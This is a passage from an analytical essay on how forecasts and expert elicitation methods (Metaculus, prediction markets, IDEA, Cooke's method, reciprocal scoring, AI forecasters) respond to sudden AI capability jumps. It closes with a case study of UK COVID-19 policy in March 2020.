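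These methods share data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Several relied on figures from Anthropic, and the forecasters warned that employees may overestimate how much AI helps them. They also published quickly and said the modelling might contain errors. The evidence is mixed on whether the world is ahead of *AI 2027*. The forecasters put the speed-up from AI five months ahead of the scenario, but in their previous update they had put overall progress at about 75% of the scenario's pace.

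The November revision may have been an overreaction, because a single uncertain report drove much of the change. The August update may have been an underreaction, because the forecasts barely changed although Anthropic was probably already progressing unusually fast. METR's next estimate should help show whether either happened. If it confirms a speed-up of about 1.7 and the forecast dates stay in 2027, the August forecasts were probably too slow to respond. If it is nearer 1.3 and the dates return to 2028 or later, the November revision was probably too large, although it could still have been right to take the report seriously.

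### Old entries in the Metaculus median

Sites such as Metaculus let people change their forecasts at any time, so the median forecast can in principle change within hours of a capability jump. But it can still lag far behind, as it did for the Riemann hypothesis. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that the Metaculus forecast for a proof was in the 2040s in July 2026 and was still around 2035 just before the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced the proof in November.

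As Mowshowitz points out, many people enter a forecast and never update it, so active forecasters probably expected a date somewhat earlier than 2035. In a hypothetical example, half of the entries are old and spread evenly between 2035 and 2055, and half are new and spread evenly between 2027 and 2037. The median of the new entries is 2032, but the old entries move the overall median to 2036 unless the site gives recent entries more weight.

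Even so, old entries can't explain the whole error. Mowshowitz doubts that the active forecasters expected anything like 2026. They had some warning, since Alpöge's timeline of the advances leading to the proof runs from an OpenAI announcement on 6 October to 16 November. Todd had been similarly cautious about famous problems, partly because he suspected a large gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having a new insight.

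If the median forecast moved slowly, people may have seen the October result and revised too little, or they may never have seen it. These two problems need different remedies, and only the history of individual entries can distinguish them. A useful comparison would include only the people who changed their forecasts after 6 October. If their dates were also near 2035, old entries were not the main problem.

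Mowshowitz also reproduces an estimate from Claude, which put the chance of a proof within a 40-day window at 0.05% and described anything above 0.5% as badly miscalibrated. This was far below even the outdated human forecast, whose median of 2035 implies about 0.8% for 40 days if the yearly chance is constant. When Claude later reviewed its estimate, it identified the failure to treat the question itself as evidence as the biggest error. People are more likely to ask whether something will happen in the next 40 days if they have heard that it may have happened already. Panelists who receive an unscheduled survey could reason in the same way.

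Sarma and colleagues report that Metaculus forecasts for artificial general intelligence also shortened, from 50 years away to five years away as of 2025. They argue that the shift is more convincing because surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power have all moved in the same direction. But these methods are only partly independent, since the same few AI releases affect all of them and forecasters read one another's work. For example, FutureSearch and the AI Futures Project both relied heavily on METR's time horizons, so a fault in METR's test would have affected both of their forecasts.

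### The P versus NP market

Outdated forecasts are less of a problem in markets, because anyone who thinks a price is out of date can profit by trading. After the Riemann proof, a market on P versus NP, another Millennium Prize problem, moved much faster than Metaculus had. P versus NP is the question of whether a computer that can quickly check the answer to a problem can always find the answer quickly too. According to Mowshowitz, the market's probability that someone would resolve it before 2028 rose from 5% to over 50% in about a week.

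If the 5% was well calibrated, a rise to 50% should happen at most one time in ten, which is unusual but far from impossible. More directly, the Riemann proof justifies that rise only if the proof is 19 times as likely when P versus NP is resolved before 2028 as when it isn't.

That ratio is plausible. Suppose the chance of AI helping to prove the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 was 10% if AI would be capable of resolving P versus NP by the end of 2027, and about 0.5% otherwise. The ratio is then 19, and the overall chance of a November proof is 1%, only slightly higher than the old Metaculus median implied. A trader who held these views beforehand could then have moved to 50% without overreacting.

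The prices for different dates were less consistent with each other. With 37 days of 2026 left, the market gave a 16% chance of a resolution before the new year. If that rate continued, the chance of a resolution before 2028 would be about 85%, but the market put it at slightly over 50%. For both prices to be right, the daily chance would have to fall by about 70% in January. Traders might have had a reason to expect that, for example if they suspected that a company already had a proof and was about to announce it. Otherwise, the price for 2026 was too high or the price for 2027 was too low.

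Mowshowitz calls the rise an overreaction, but thinks that the old 5% was too low as well as that the 16% for 2026 was too high. Mowshowitz has no strong opinion on the new price for a resolution before 2028 and thinks that the prices for later dates are too low. If that is right, traders overreacted about the next few weeks and underreacted about the following years, the reverse of the pattern in sports betting. The market may also have been small, since Mowshowitz had not heard of it before that week. If few people were watching, the 5% could have been as outdated as an old entry on Metaculus.

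Later prices can help show whether traders overreacted in November, but they need a correction for the passing of time. A 50% chance of a resolution before 2028 should fall to about 42% by late February 2027 if nothing happens, because less time is left. A fall to 20% without any discouraging news would suggest an overreaction.

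## Methods for collecting judgment while capabilities are moving

Most established methods for collecting expert judgment ask people to study a question, compare their reasoning and answer again, which takes longer than the week in which traders revised the P versus NP market. Organisers who want a new forecast after a capability jump must decide which steps are worth waiting for and which they can prepare beforehand.

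### Delphi and IDEA

Delphi, which researchers at RAND developed in the 1950s, collects estimates in rounds. Experts answer separately and anonymously, a coordinator sends everyone a summary, and the experts answer again. Anonymity stops senior or talkative people from dominating. But in the standard version the experts never discuss the questions, so they may not notice that they have interpreted a question differently from one another.

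The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) adds a discussion between two rounds of estimates. *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*, by Hemming, Burgman and colleagues, gives the fullest instructions. It recommends recruiting 10 to 20 people, who first investigate the questions and answer privately. For a quantity, each person gives the lowest plausible value, the highest, a best guess, and their confidence that the truth lies in the range. The extremes come first so that people don't anchor on their best guess.

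The coordinator then converts all the ranges to the same confidence level. Suppose an expert's best guess for a time horizon is 5 hours, with 60% confidence in a range of 3 to 8 hours. To get an 80% range, the coordinator stretches each side by 80/60, which gives 2.3 to 9 hours. The experts see everyone's ranges under code names and discuss what could make the answer higher or lower, but they don't have to agree. Each expert then gives a second private estimate, and the coordinator averages these second estimates.

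Preparation takes two weeks to four months, and the elicitation takes two to six weeks. A team that started from nothing on the day of a jump would finish between four weeks and five and a half months later. If time horizons double every four months, they would grow by 17% in the shorter period and 2.6-fold in the longer one. Much of the preparation, such as recruiting people and writing questions, doesn't depend on what the jump turns out to be, so organisers can do it in advance.

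*Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* (Hemming, Walshe and colleagues, 2018) tested the method on questions about the Great Barrier Reef. Seventy-six people in eight groups answered the first round, and 58 stayed for the second. The exercise took five weeks by teleconference and email. Of the 44 people who changed at least one best guess, 36 became more accurate. The median group's 80% ranges contained 69% of the outcomes before the discussion and 77% afterwards.

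Discussion was especially useful when someone had misread a question. One participant corrected an estimate of starfish density from 60 to 0.6. In an example from the guide, one group's average estimate fell from 10.16 to 0.32 after three people revised their answers. The true figure was 0.14. Expert panels on AI are likely to have similar misunderstandings, particularly after METR changes its tasks.

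The evidence is weaker that discussion improves forecasts once everyone understands the question. The reef study had no control group, so participants may have improved just by reviewing their answers. The typical participant changed only three of 13 best guesses. Hemming and colleagues interpret this as strong anchoring, although some participants may have had no good reason to change. Group averages improved on only about half of the questions where they changed.

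The study also found that groups of five to nine did as well as the average of all 58 people, and that neither years of experience nor self-rated expertise predicted accuracy. A dozen people on standby might therefore be enough for a quick first answer, provided that some have access to different information.

IDEA usually averages the experts' lower and upper bounds, a method that may have made the German and Polish crowd's ranges too narrow. The guide recommends it because it is simple, but acknowledges that it did poorly in large tests against averaging whole distributions (a linear pool). After a jump, some experts may expect a new trend and others a one-off rise, so a linear pool is probably the better choice because it keeps their disagreement visible.

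### Weights from test questions

Cooke's method, which the risk analyst Roger Cooke developed in the late 1980s, gives some experts more influence than others. Experts first answer test questions to which only the organisers know the answers (Calleo, 2026, *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*). For each question, they give a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile. These percentiles divide the possible answers into four bins, which in the long run should contain 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true answers.

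The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would have produced a pattern at least as far from those percentages. The information score is higher when an expert's ranges are narrower. An expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores, or zero if the calibration score is below a cut-off. The organisers then use the weights to combine the experts' answers to the real questions in a linear pool.

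Cooke and Goossens compared this method with equal weights in 45 studies, and it scored higher in 44. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) points out that their comparison tested the weights on the same questions used to set them, and used the method's own score. Colson and Cooke later made a fairer comparison with data from 73 studies, holding back some questions to test the weights. Hemming and colleagues cite a review of 73 studies as evidence that weighting by performance can improve group judgments.

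The number of test questions is often small. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) cites Bolger and Rowe's estimate that ten questions are too few to establish whether experts are calibrated, and that detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration would take 1,546 judgments.

A capability jump creates a further problem. In an invented example, two experts answer ten test questions. One follows the trend closely and gives narrow ranges, with an information score of 2. The other leaves room for a jump and gives wide ranges, with an information score of 1. The bins run from below the 5th percentile to above the 95th.

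| Test period | Expert | True answers in each bin | Calibration score | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the jump | Narrow ranges | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.83 | 75% |
| Before the jump | Wide ranges | 0, 5, 5, 0 | 0.55 | 25% |
| After the jump | Narrow ranges | 0, 2, 4, 4 | 0.006 | 2% |
| After the jump | Wide ranges | 0, 3, 6, 1 | 0.49 | 98% |

Before the jump, an expert who gives wide ranges looks needlessly cautious and gets less weight than one who gives narrow ranges. A pool that kept those weights after the jump would rely mostly on the expert who was less prepared for it.

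The new weights would be unreliable too, because a single jump may have caused all four of the narrow expert's bad misses. The usual calibration score assumes that test questions are independent. When the questions shared a common cause in Calleo's simulations, the score rejected up to 68% of perfectly calibrated experts at a threshold that should reject 5%. In three real studies, 18 to 21 test questions carried as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones. If every pair of questions has an underlying correlation of at least 0.25, no number of questions can carry more information than about 15 independent ones.

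People have already used the method to forecast the effects of a shock. *Anticipated impacts of Brexit scenarios on UK food prices* (2019) weighted experts' forecasts of prices after Brexit by how well they judged past changes in food prices. This assumes that experts who are good at judging ordinary price changes are also good at judging the effects of leaving a trading bloc, which may be true even though the skills differ.

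The other evidence on whether performance weights stay useful is also indirect. Weighting McAndrew and Reich's COVID-19 panel by past performance helped little, and the experts who beat superforecasters on AI in the 2022 tournament did worse than them on climate technology. Weights earned on AI questions during fast progress may therefore reward people for expecting fast progress. It seems safer to start with equal weights after a jump and to use performance weights only after several unrelated questions have resolved.

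Organisers would also need new test questions. Results that METR has measured but not yet published could supply some, though some of the most useful experts might already know them. *Co‐designing and building an expert‐elicited non‐parametric Bayesian network model*, a study of an oyster parasite, combined IDEA with 15 test questions and a two-day workshop. Two specialists could not take part because they had helped to write the test questions, a significant loss in a small field.

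### Platforms that stay open

Open platforms such as Metaculus let attentive forecasters update as soon as capabilities jump, although forecasts that haven't been updated can slow the change in the published median. Alexander complains that people exploit the wording of the resolution rules, and adds that these platforms cover only a small sample of general-interest questions. A policymaker may need an answer to a narrower question that nobody has posted.

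*Bioengineering horizon scan 2020* reports that IDEA performed well relative to prediction markets in early studies. A slower method therefore need not be less accurate, but a market can provide a provisional estimate before an IDEA group has begun estimating.

### Paying forecasters to predict each other

Platforms and test questions offer little incentive to think hard about a question that won't resolve for decades, or that can never resolve because it concerns a policy nobody adopted. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes dividing skilled forecasters into two separate panels and paying each person for coming close to the other panel's median. If people expect the other panel to research the question carefully, the best way to match its answer is to research it carefully too.

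Rewarding forecasters for agreeing with each other works only if they expect others to answer carefully. Karger and colleagues imagine three people forecasting deaths from pandemics over the next century, who win a prize only if their answers agree. All three could win by answering zero without doing any research. But if the other two know that one of them will always do the research, and believe that careful research leads to the same answer, they have to do it too.

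In June 2021 the researchers tested the method on 1,284 members of the public, who forecast ten outcomes for the end of that month, including COVID-19 cases, oil prices and the weather. One randomly chosen group competed for prizes based on how well their forecasts matched the real outcomes, scored with the Brier method. Another competed to match a panel of superforecasters, and a control group had no incentive to be accurate. Scores are in standard deviations relative to the control group's average, and lower is better.

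| Group | Accuracy of median forecast | Accuracy of full range |
|---|---|---|
| No accuracy incentive | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Reciprocal scoring | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Scored on outcomes | −0.53 | −0.61 |

Reciprocal scoring was about as good as scoring on the outcomes for median forecasts (p = 0.40) and slightly worse for full ranges (p = 0.03). Forecasters scored by either method beat the control group on both measures.

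The experiment tested the method under easier conditions than the researchers designed it for. The 17 superforecasters whose answers the reciprocal group tried to match were competing to predict real outcomes, so they had a direct reason to be accurate. On a question about 2100, each panel could be scored only against the other's answers. The test also covered less than four weeks of fairly ordinary events.

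Their second study used two panels that only predicted each other's forecasts. In the summer of 2020, two teams of about a dozen proven forecasters estimated US COVID-19 deaths with and without 13 policies, 11 of them single measures and two bundles. They finished in two weeks, including four days of independent work before they saw their teammates' views. The teams ranked the policies similarly, with a correlation of 0.83 for lives saved in 2020.

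The teams expected the most from a bundle of a federal mask mandate, free masks and a three-week stay-at-home order, which they thought would save over 40,000 lives that year. They ranked a $20 billion vaccine prize last. Later research supported some of the ranking, such as the low positions of contact tracing and bans on gatherings of more than 50 people. But the teams rated the stay-at-home order as the best single policy, and several later studies found only weak evidence for such orders. Karger and colleagues suggest that the teams and the studies differ partly because the order in the forecasting question was stricter than most real ones.

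The forecasters also underestimated how many people would die without any new policy. Their median forecast for 2020 was 280,000 deaths, but a later official count was just under 379,000. For 2021 it was about 110,000, and the country had almost three times that many by the end of September. The two teams' close agreement was therefore a poor guide to how accurately they had forecast the number of deaths, though the ranking of policies could still be right.

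The main objection to reciprocal scoring is that it rewards shared error. Suppose a forecaster believes that the time horizon will be 12 hours but expects the other panel to say 6. If paid on the real outcome, the forecaster would say 12. In the researchers' model of reciprocal scoring, people care about both being right and winning the prize. The best answer is then 9 hours if the two matter equally, and 7.5 if the prize matters three times as much.

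Karger and colleagues reply that people with strong records have little reason to expect bias from one another. This is less reassuring for AI, where forecasters with strong records have repeatedly underestimated progress and now know they have. In an anonymous survey after the COVID-19 exercise, seven of 19 participants said they had sometimes reported something other than what they believed, with an average difference of 15%.

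One proposed answer to private information is to use large teams. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding a fact, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.5%. But if the fact is a confidential result inside an AI company, each person's chance might be 1%, and the whole team would then miss it 61% of the time. Someone who knew the result would also lose money by using it.

Reciprocal scoring therefore seems more useful for comparing AI policies than for estimating how far capabilities have jumped. One untested idea is that organisers could reduce the incentive to repeat shared errors by mixing in questions that resolve within months and paying for those based on the outcome, without telling people which scoring method applies to which question.

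### Asking AI systems

Organisers can consult an AI forecaster again as soon as news arrives. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, asked FutureSearch's system for the chance that US respiratory infections would halve by 2040. The system returned 7%, with 212 sources, in five minutes and for $8. Alexander estimates that a team of human superforecasters would take weeks and cost thousands of dollars. A competing AI system gave 8.8% and a human superforecaster 5–10%.

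AI forecasting systems are now close to the best human forecasters on ordinary questions. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on the institute's benchmark. Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters' median on questions from prediction platforms, which usually require more judgment than questions about data series.

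"Statistically indistinguishable" means the test did not detect a difference, though one may still exist. The institute last collected superforecasters' answers in 2024, so it has to estimate how they would have done on the newer questions. It acknowledges that this estimate becomes less reliable over time, and it planned a new round with superforecasters for the autumn.

Good Judgment had already criticised how the institute presented earlier results. In February 2026 the institute's summary of a LEAP wave called superforecasters the most bullish group about AI forecasting, because their median date for AI beating them on ForecastBench was 2028, compared with 2030 for experts. Good Judgment objected in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* that the summary left out a passage from the full report in which many forecasters doubted that such a win would mean much, partly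 because the human scores dated from 2024 and developers could enter many systems until one succeeded by chance.

After the July announcement, Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* added that the 2024 superforecasters had worked largely alone and rarely updated their answers, whereas they normally work in teams and update as a group. It also noted that an earlier model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it was shown. Copying a good price is sensible on an ordinary day, but after a capability jump the price may be out of date, as the Metaculus date for the Riemann hypothesis was, and a forecast copied from it would be too.

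Metaculus avoids relying on old human scores by running new contests between people and AI systems. In summer 2026, its ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points a question (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). Equally good teams would show a gap at least that large about 94% of the time (p = 0.935). The professionals had led by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. In the 2026 contest, four professionals still beat every individual bot, and a team of all 274 bots did much worse than the top ten, so the result depends on which systems the organiser chooses.

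Forecasts about AI itself have a worse record. In mid-2026, human and AI forecasters gave AI about a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem that year. After the Navier–Stokes result, that forecast had a Brier score of 0.90. One miss would prove little, but Alexander says that both kinds of forecaster have underestimated AI progress every year. Claude's estimate of a 0.05% chance of a proof of the Riemann hypothesis was also too low.

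AI forecasters' use of historical rates, an advantage for most questions, may be part of the explanation. de Neufville, who works with one of the companies, estimates in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) that an AI system can do a week of human research in half an hour and support almost every part of a forecast with such rates. But the historical rate strongly suggested that a problem mathematicians had failed to solve for decades would not be solved that year.

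AI systems have also had trouble with conditional forecasts, which are estimates of how likely one event is if another occurs. Around November 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute found that they did significantly worse on these than on ordinary questions. Newer systems may be better, but as of November 2026 the institute was still preparing a test to measure any improvement.

Collecting judgments quickly from AI systems doesn't solve the problem of shared error. Running one system 50 times doesn't provide 50 independent opinions, and different systems may rely on the same articles and market prices.

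### A design for the weeks after a jump

Sarma and colleagues argue that annual assessments will be too slow if transformative AI arrives in the late 2020s, and they call for frequent monitoring and more conditional questions. They support these proposals with reasoning but don't test them. Much of the design below, which combines parts of the methods above, is also reasoned but untested.

Suppose a panel of 200 people forecasts in January 2027 what the longest 80% time horizon will be at the end of that year, and the median forecast is 16 hours. On 1 March, a testing organisation publishes a result of 14 hours, up from a previous best of 6 hours.

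| When | Step | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Day 0 | Freeze and date every existing answer | Reasoned |
| Day 0 | Run AI forecasters with and without the new result | AI forecasters tested on ordinary questions; the comparison is reasoned |
| Days 1–3 | Ask the same people again, privately | Repeated panels tested; this timing is reasoned |
| Days 1–3 | Ask for ranges | Tested |
| Days 1–3 | Ask for conditional forecasts | A few tests with people; AI did poorly |
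| Days 1–3 | Record what evidence each person had seen | Reasoned |
| Day 4 | Remove old answers from the current median | Partly tested |
| Days 4–14 | Discuss, then collect a second private answer | Tested, but without a control group |
| Day 28 | Ask a random half of the panel once more | Reasoned |

Freezing the answers means saving each one with its date and the version of the test it referred to, and labelling the 16-hour median as a forecast made before 1 March. If news breaks while a survey is open, the organisers should report the answers from before and after it separately. LEAP's organisers could have split the eighth wave's answers this way at 8 May.

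The organisers can run the AI forecasters on the same day. They should run the same version of each system with the new result and with its searches limited to pages published before the result, repeating both runs several times to see how much the answers vary by chance. The difference between the two sets of answers shows how much the result changes that system's forecast, though not how much it should change anyone's. A system that gives nearly the same answer in both cases is probably either not using the result or copying an old forecast.

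Suppose that 120 of the 200 panelists reply by day 3, with a new median of 26 hours. Suppose also that their median in January was 18 hours, compared with 16 for the full panel, because optimists replied faster. Their own median has then risen by 8 hours, but comparing it with the full panel's January median would show a rise of 10. The organisers need the frozen January answers to correct for this.

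The current median should exclude the other 80 answers, but the archive should keep them. If they are all below the 120 new ones, including them would put the median at the new answers' 17th percentile. Some evidence supports removing them. Sell and colleagues improved their disease forecasts by using only the most recent ones. In the reef study, adding the first-round answers of people who had dropped out made the groups slightly less accurate. Neither test involved a jump in capabilities, and old answers should do more harm after one.

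Each panelist should give five percentiles for the end of 2027 and for the end of 2029, since a one-off rise and a faster trend differ much more at the later date. Conditional questions should concern evidence that is likely to arrive soon. For example, a panelist might give a 40% chance that the next model tested will pass 20 hours, a 60% chance of a 40-hour horizon by December if it does, and a 15% chance if it doesn't. Their overall probability of a 40-hour horizon by December should then be 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.15, or 33%. If they separately answered 50%, the organisers can ask them to reconsider. When the next result comes out, the organisers can publish the matching conditional forecast the same day, without waiting for a new survey.

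Questions about policies need more careful wording. A government might restrict AI because a dangerous model already exists, so forecasters who think restrictions help could still reasonably expect more danger if there are restrictions. Karger and colleagues avoided this problem in their COVID-19 exercise by asking people to assume that each policy took effect immediately and that everything else stayed the same.

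Panelists can record their evidence on a short checklist, marking whether they had read the new result, seen other people's forecasts of it, used the model, or seen unpublished results, without giving confidential details. Suppose the 20 people who had used the model before 1 March forecast 24 hours in January and 26 now, while everyone else moved from 15 to 26. That would suggest that much of the jump reflected an existing ability that most of the panel discovered late. The checklist also shows how many forecasts rely on the same published number.

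After everyone has answered privately, small groups can discuss the answers, as in IDEA, and each person can answer once more. A two-week schedule is realistic for a prepared panel, since the COVID-19 teams completed independent work, discussion and revision in that time. The organisers should combine the answers in an equally weighted linear pool and publish the day-3 forecast as provisional.

On day 28 the organisers ask a random half of the panel again, to see whether the first reaction lasts. They should choose this date before the jump, because otherwise they might wait until the answers look settled. If another important result appears before day 28, which could happen often at the pace of 2026, they can no longer separate a delayed reaction from a response to newer evidence.

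## Whether early forecasts fixed later policy

A panel that revises its forecast within days of a capability jump helps a government only if the government then revises the policies it built on the old forecast. Early numbers may keep their influence, as anchors do in the laboratory. But experimenters can compare people who saw an anchor with people who didn't, and nobody can rerun March 2020 without Imperial College's modelling. Four things should be true before we blame an early forecast for a late policy:

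1. Officials used the forecast in making the decision.
2. Later evidence revised or refuted it.
3. The policy did not change in response.
4. Law, cost or politics does not explain the delay better.

A citation doesn't satisfy the first condition. McAndrew and Reich sent their COVID-19 panel's forecasts to health agencies, for example, but that doesn't show that anyone acted on them. The fourth condition, which substitutes for a control group, is the hardest to establish because officials usually have several reasons for waiting.

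The second condition requires a forecast that could be proved wrong, but many well-known pandemic projections describe what would happen if nobody acted. If a model projects 500,000 deaths without restrictions, and a government imposes restrictions and 75,000 people die, the model may still have been right. Evidence can still refute the model's inputs, such as the share of infected people who need a hospital bed.

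### Report 9 as a scenario

The Imperial College COVID-19 Response Team published *Impact of non-pharmaceutical interventions (NPIs) to reduce COVID-19 mortality and healthcare demand*, usually called Report 9, on 16 March 2020. The report compared mitigation, which slows an epidemic and lowers its peak, with suppression, which cuts contact until each infected person infects fewer than one other on average. With no restrictions and no change in behaviour, the model projected about 510,000 deaths in Great Britain and 2.2 million in the United States.

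Neil Ferguson, who led the work, told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) that modellers include a scenario without intervention because it is the only way to measure what intervention could achieve. Deaths in the model are proportional to the assumed fatality rate. He argued that mitigation would have overwhelmed hospitals even at a rate of 0.3%, about a third of what several studies later estimated for the first wave.

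Some of the other inputs were wrong. The team assumed that 4.4% of infected people would need hospital treatment, but the true figure was closer to 3%. It also overestimated how long patients would stay in intensive care and underestimated how fast the epidemic would grow. As a result, its suppression scenarios overestimated peak demand for intensive care. They also underestimated deaths in the first wave, because the UK started suppression later than in any of the scenarios.

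The widely quoted figure of 20,000 deaths was closer to a forecast. On 16 March the prime minister, Boris Johnson, asked people to avoid unnecessary contact. INGSA's *Prime Minister issues social distancing advisory, tells Britons to avoid non-essential contact* (2020), an entry in a tracker of pandemic policies, links the request to modelling that suggested the approach could cut deaths from 260,000 to 20,000. By the end of the year 75,346 people had died, though the comparison is rough because the government didn't apply the modelled measures at the modelled times. The low figure did not keep restrictions weak, since a week after the request the government imposed a lockdown stricter than anything in Report 9.

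### What moved the UK government in March

The government had seen a scenario with a death toll of this size before Report 9. In a 28 February briefing quoted by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023), officials described a "reasonable worst case" in which about 80% of the population caught the virus and up to 1% of those infected died. In a country of about 67 million, that is up to 536,000 deaths.

The label may have made the number easier to dismiss. On 3 March the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE), which advises the UK government, said the fatality rate would probably be lower than in the worst case. Ferguson disagreed and thought 1% was likely. In his statement to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, he recalled feeling that officials considered the projections unlikely. On 10 March he asked officials from the prime minister's office whether they knew what an epidemic with 4,000 to 6,000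 deaths a day would feel like.

At a SAGE meeting on 13 March, Ferguson asked the health service's representatives whether it could cope with the patients expected under any of the mitigation plans. They said no, by his account for the first time at a SAGE meeting. The next day he sent the government slides comparing mitigation with suppression, and he believes senior ministers saw them on 15 March. Report 9, which recommended suppression, reached the government on 16 March, but Ferguson says the UK had "fundamentally" made that decision the day before. The government used Imperial's modelling, so the first condition holds for the research, but the published report came too late to have caused the change.

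Policy then changed quickly. In the minutes of the *Sixteenth SAGE meeting on Wuhan Coronavirus (Covid-19), 16th March 2020* (2020), SAGE still considered school closures one of the less effective single measures, though perhaps a necessary one. Two days later, at the *Seventeenth SAGE meeting on Covid-19, 18th March 2020* (2020), it advised closing schools nationally as soon as practicable, and the government announced the closures that day.

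Estimates of the epidemic's growth changed just as fast. On 16 March SAGE estimated that cases might be doubling every 5–6 days. On 20 March Chris Whitty, the chief medical officer, told ministers that infections were likely to double every 4–5 days, according to extracts published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023). The government's modelling group gave a range of 3–5 days that same day. By 29 March the *Reasonable Worst Case Planning Scenario* (2020) used 3.3 days. The table shows how much cases would grow in two weeks at each rate. SAGE expected measures to take two to three weeks to show any effect.

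| Date | Estimated doubling time | Growth in two weeks |
|---|---|---|
| 16 March | 5–6 days | 5- to 7-fold |
| 20 March (Whitty) | 4–5 days | 7- to 11-fold |
| 20 March (modelling group) | 3–5 days | 7- to 25-fold |
| 29 March | 3.3 days | 19-fold |

The government tightened restrictions as the estimates worsened, which is the opposite of anchoring. *SAGE 15 minutes* (2020) contains one small sign of incomplete revision. On 13 March, the scientists realised that the UK had more cases than they had thought because their data ran 5 to 7 days behind, but they kept broadly the same expected trajectory and time to peak. If cases were doubling every 3.3 days, a six-day delay would hide a 3.5-fold increase.

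### Why mitigation lasted until mid-March

The best candidate for anchoring is the assumption, taken from influenza planning, that the country could only slow the virus. Ferguson could not recall any meeting with policymakers before 2020 that discussed long-term suppression of a pandemic. According to NHS Providers' *Covid 19 public inquiry module 2 week 3*, Professor Costello, another witness, called the reliance on influenza guidance a "fatal error" because it assumed that nobody could suppress the virus. Costello added that the assumption removed pressure on the government to expand testing and contact tracing.

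Officials clearly used the assumption. According to Ferguson, all of SAGE's discussions before 13 March about when to intervene took mitigation as the goal, and this affected their answer. Suppression works best when it starts as early as possible, but mitigation should start later, preferably about a month before the peak, so that it lowers the peak but doesn't stop the epidemic, which would leave most people without immunity.

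Evidence against the assumption arrived in February. Ferguson had doubted that China's restrictions could make its epidemic shrink, but by the third week of the month he had changed his mind after seeing the Chinese data. SAGE's minutes for 25 February recorded that such measures could stop the epidemic growing and that the UK could realistically expect the same effect. The government changed its approach 20 days later.

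During that time the advisers favoured mitigation partly out of habit and partly because they expected the virus to return once restrictions ended. Whitty worried that it would return in winter, when hospitals are busiest. On 13 March SAGE agreed unanimously that complete suppression would lead to a second peak. This forecast was broadly right, because the UK had a second wave that autumn.

The more doubtful step was to infer that, because the virus would return, suppression would only delay the deaths. Delay saves many lives if a vaccine arrives before the second wave has run its course. Ferguson couldn't recall any serious discussion at SAGE before late March or early April of when vaccines might be available. The UK began vaccinating in December.

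BBC News reported that Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser, later said the scientists had been "wrong" to think they could control the wave precisely. So officials used an early assumption, and policy lagged after evidence undermined part of it, but there are other strong explanations for the lag. Ferguson himself had doubted that the country could sustain months of severe restrictions, and thought on 10 March that they could do more harm than the disease. Testing was too limited to show how far the virus had spread. The government's action plan, published on 3 March, also began with containment, and Ferguson recalls, with some uncertainty, that Whitty was uncomfortable about making the UK the first European country to abandon it.

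The influenza assumption therefore probably contributed to a delay of up to about three weeks, but as a complete explanation it fails the fourth condition. The mistake was also mostly about which strategies were possible. A better forecast of deaths would not necessarily have corrected it, since the government's worst-case estimate was already roughly the right size.

In *Module 2 Report*, published in November 2025, Hallett, the chair of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, called February 2020 "a lost month". She cited evidence that a lockdown one week earlier would have reduced first-wave deaths in England by 48%, or about 23,000. That figure comes from a modelled scenario, and the head of the statistics regulator wrote to the Inquiry in February 2026 about how the report presented its modelling, according to the Inquiry's *Inquiry Module Reports* page.

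### Late decisions despite good forecasts

The UK government was slow again in the autumn of 2020, but an outdated forecast does not explain this delay. Hallett found that scientists had predicted the second wave from early in the pandemic, and that data and testing had improved. The government still imposed weak restrictions in England before ordering a second lockdown on 5 November. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report ‘In Brief’ summary* concludes that a short lockdown in late September or early October might have avoided the second lockdown.

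The UK's four governments provide a rough comparison, because they faced the same virus with similar scientific knowledge. Scotland quickly introduced strict local measures and avoided a nationwide lockdown that autumn. Wales received advice on 5 October that it needed further restrictions and began a two-week lockdown 18 days later. In Northern Ireland, advisers recommended six weeks of restrictions, but a politically divided executive chose four. These differences point to politics and administration, because an early forecast that all four had seen can't explain them.

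Policy also followed new evidence in 2021, when the more transmissible Delta variant appeared and all four governments postponed easing restrictions so that more people could get vaccinated first.

In the United States, President Trump cited Report 9's figure of 2.2 million deaths without action when he extended federal distancing guidelines on 29 March 2020 to the end of April. Two days later the White House presented a range of 100,000 to 240,000 deaths with the measures in place. Reported deaths passed 240,000 before the end of the year. But the federal guidelines lapsed on 30 April, and state governors made most of the decisions about restrictions. A forecast that was too low may have encouraged some of them to reopen, but they also faced closed businesses, lost tax revenue and public protests.

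### Survey medians in AI policy documents

AI surveys have a weaker connection to policy. Sarma and colleagues, who wrote mainly for US policymakers, quoted the median of 2047 from the 2023 AI Impacts survey. It was the latest available figure because the next survey's results were still unpublished. After September 2026, the 2023 survey was no longer the latest.

Sarma and colleagues also warned readers not to rely on the date. They considered the general shift towards earlier forecasts a strong signal but predictions of specific years a weak one. They advised governments to prepare for a range of possible futures, which would give the median forecast little influence over any decision.

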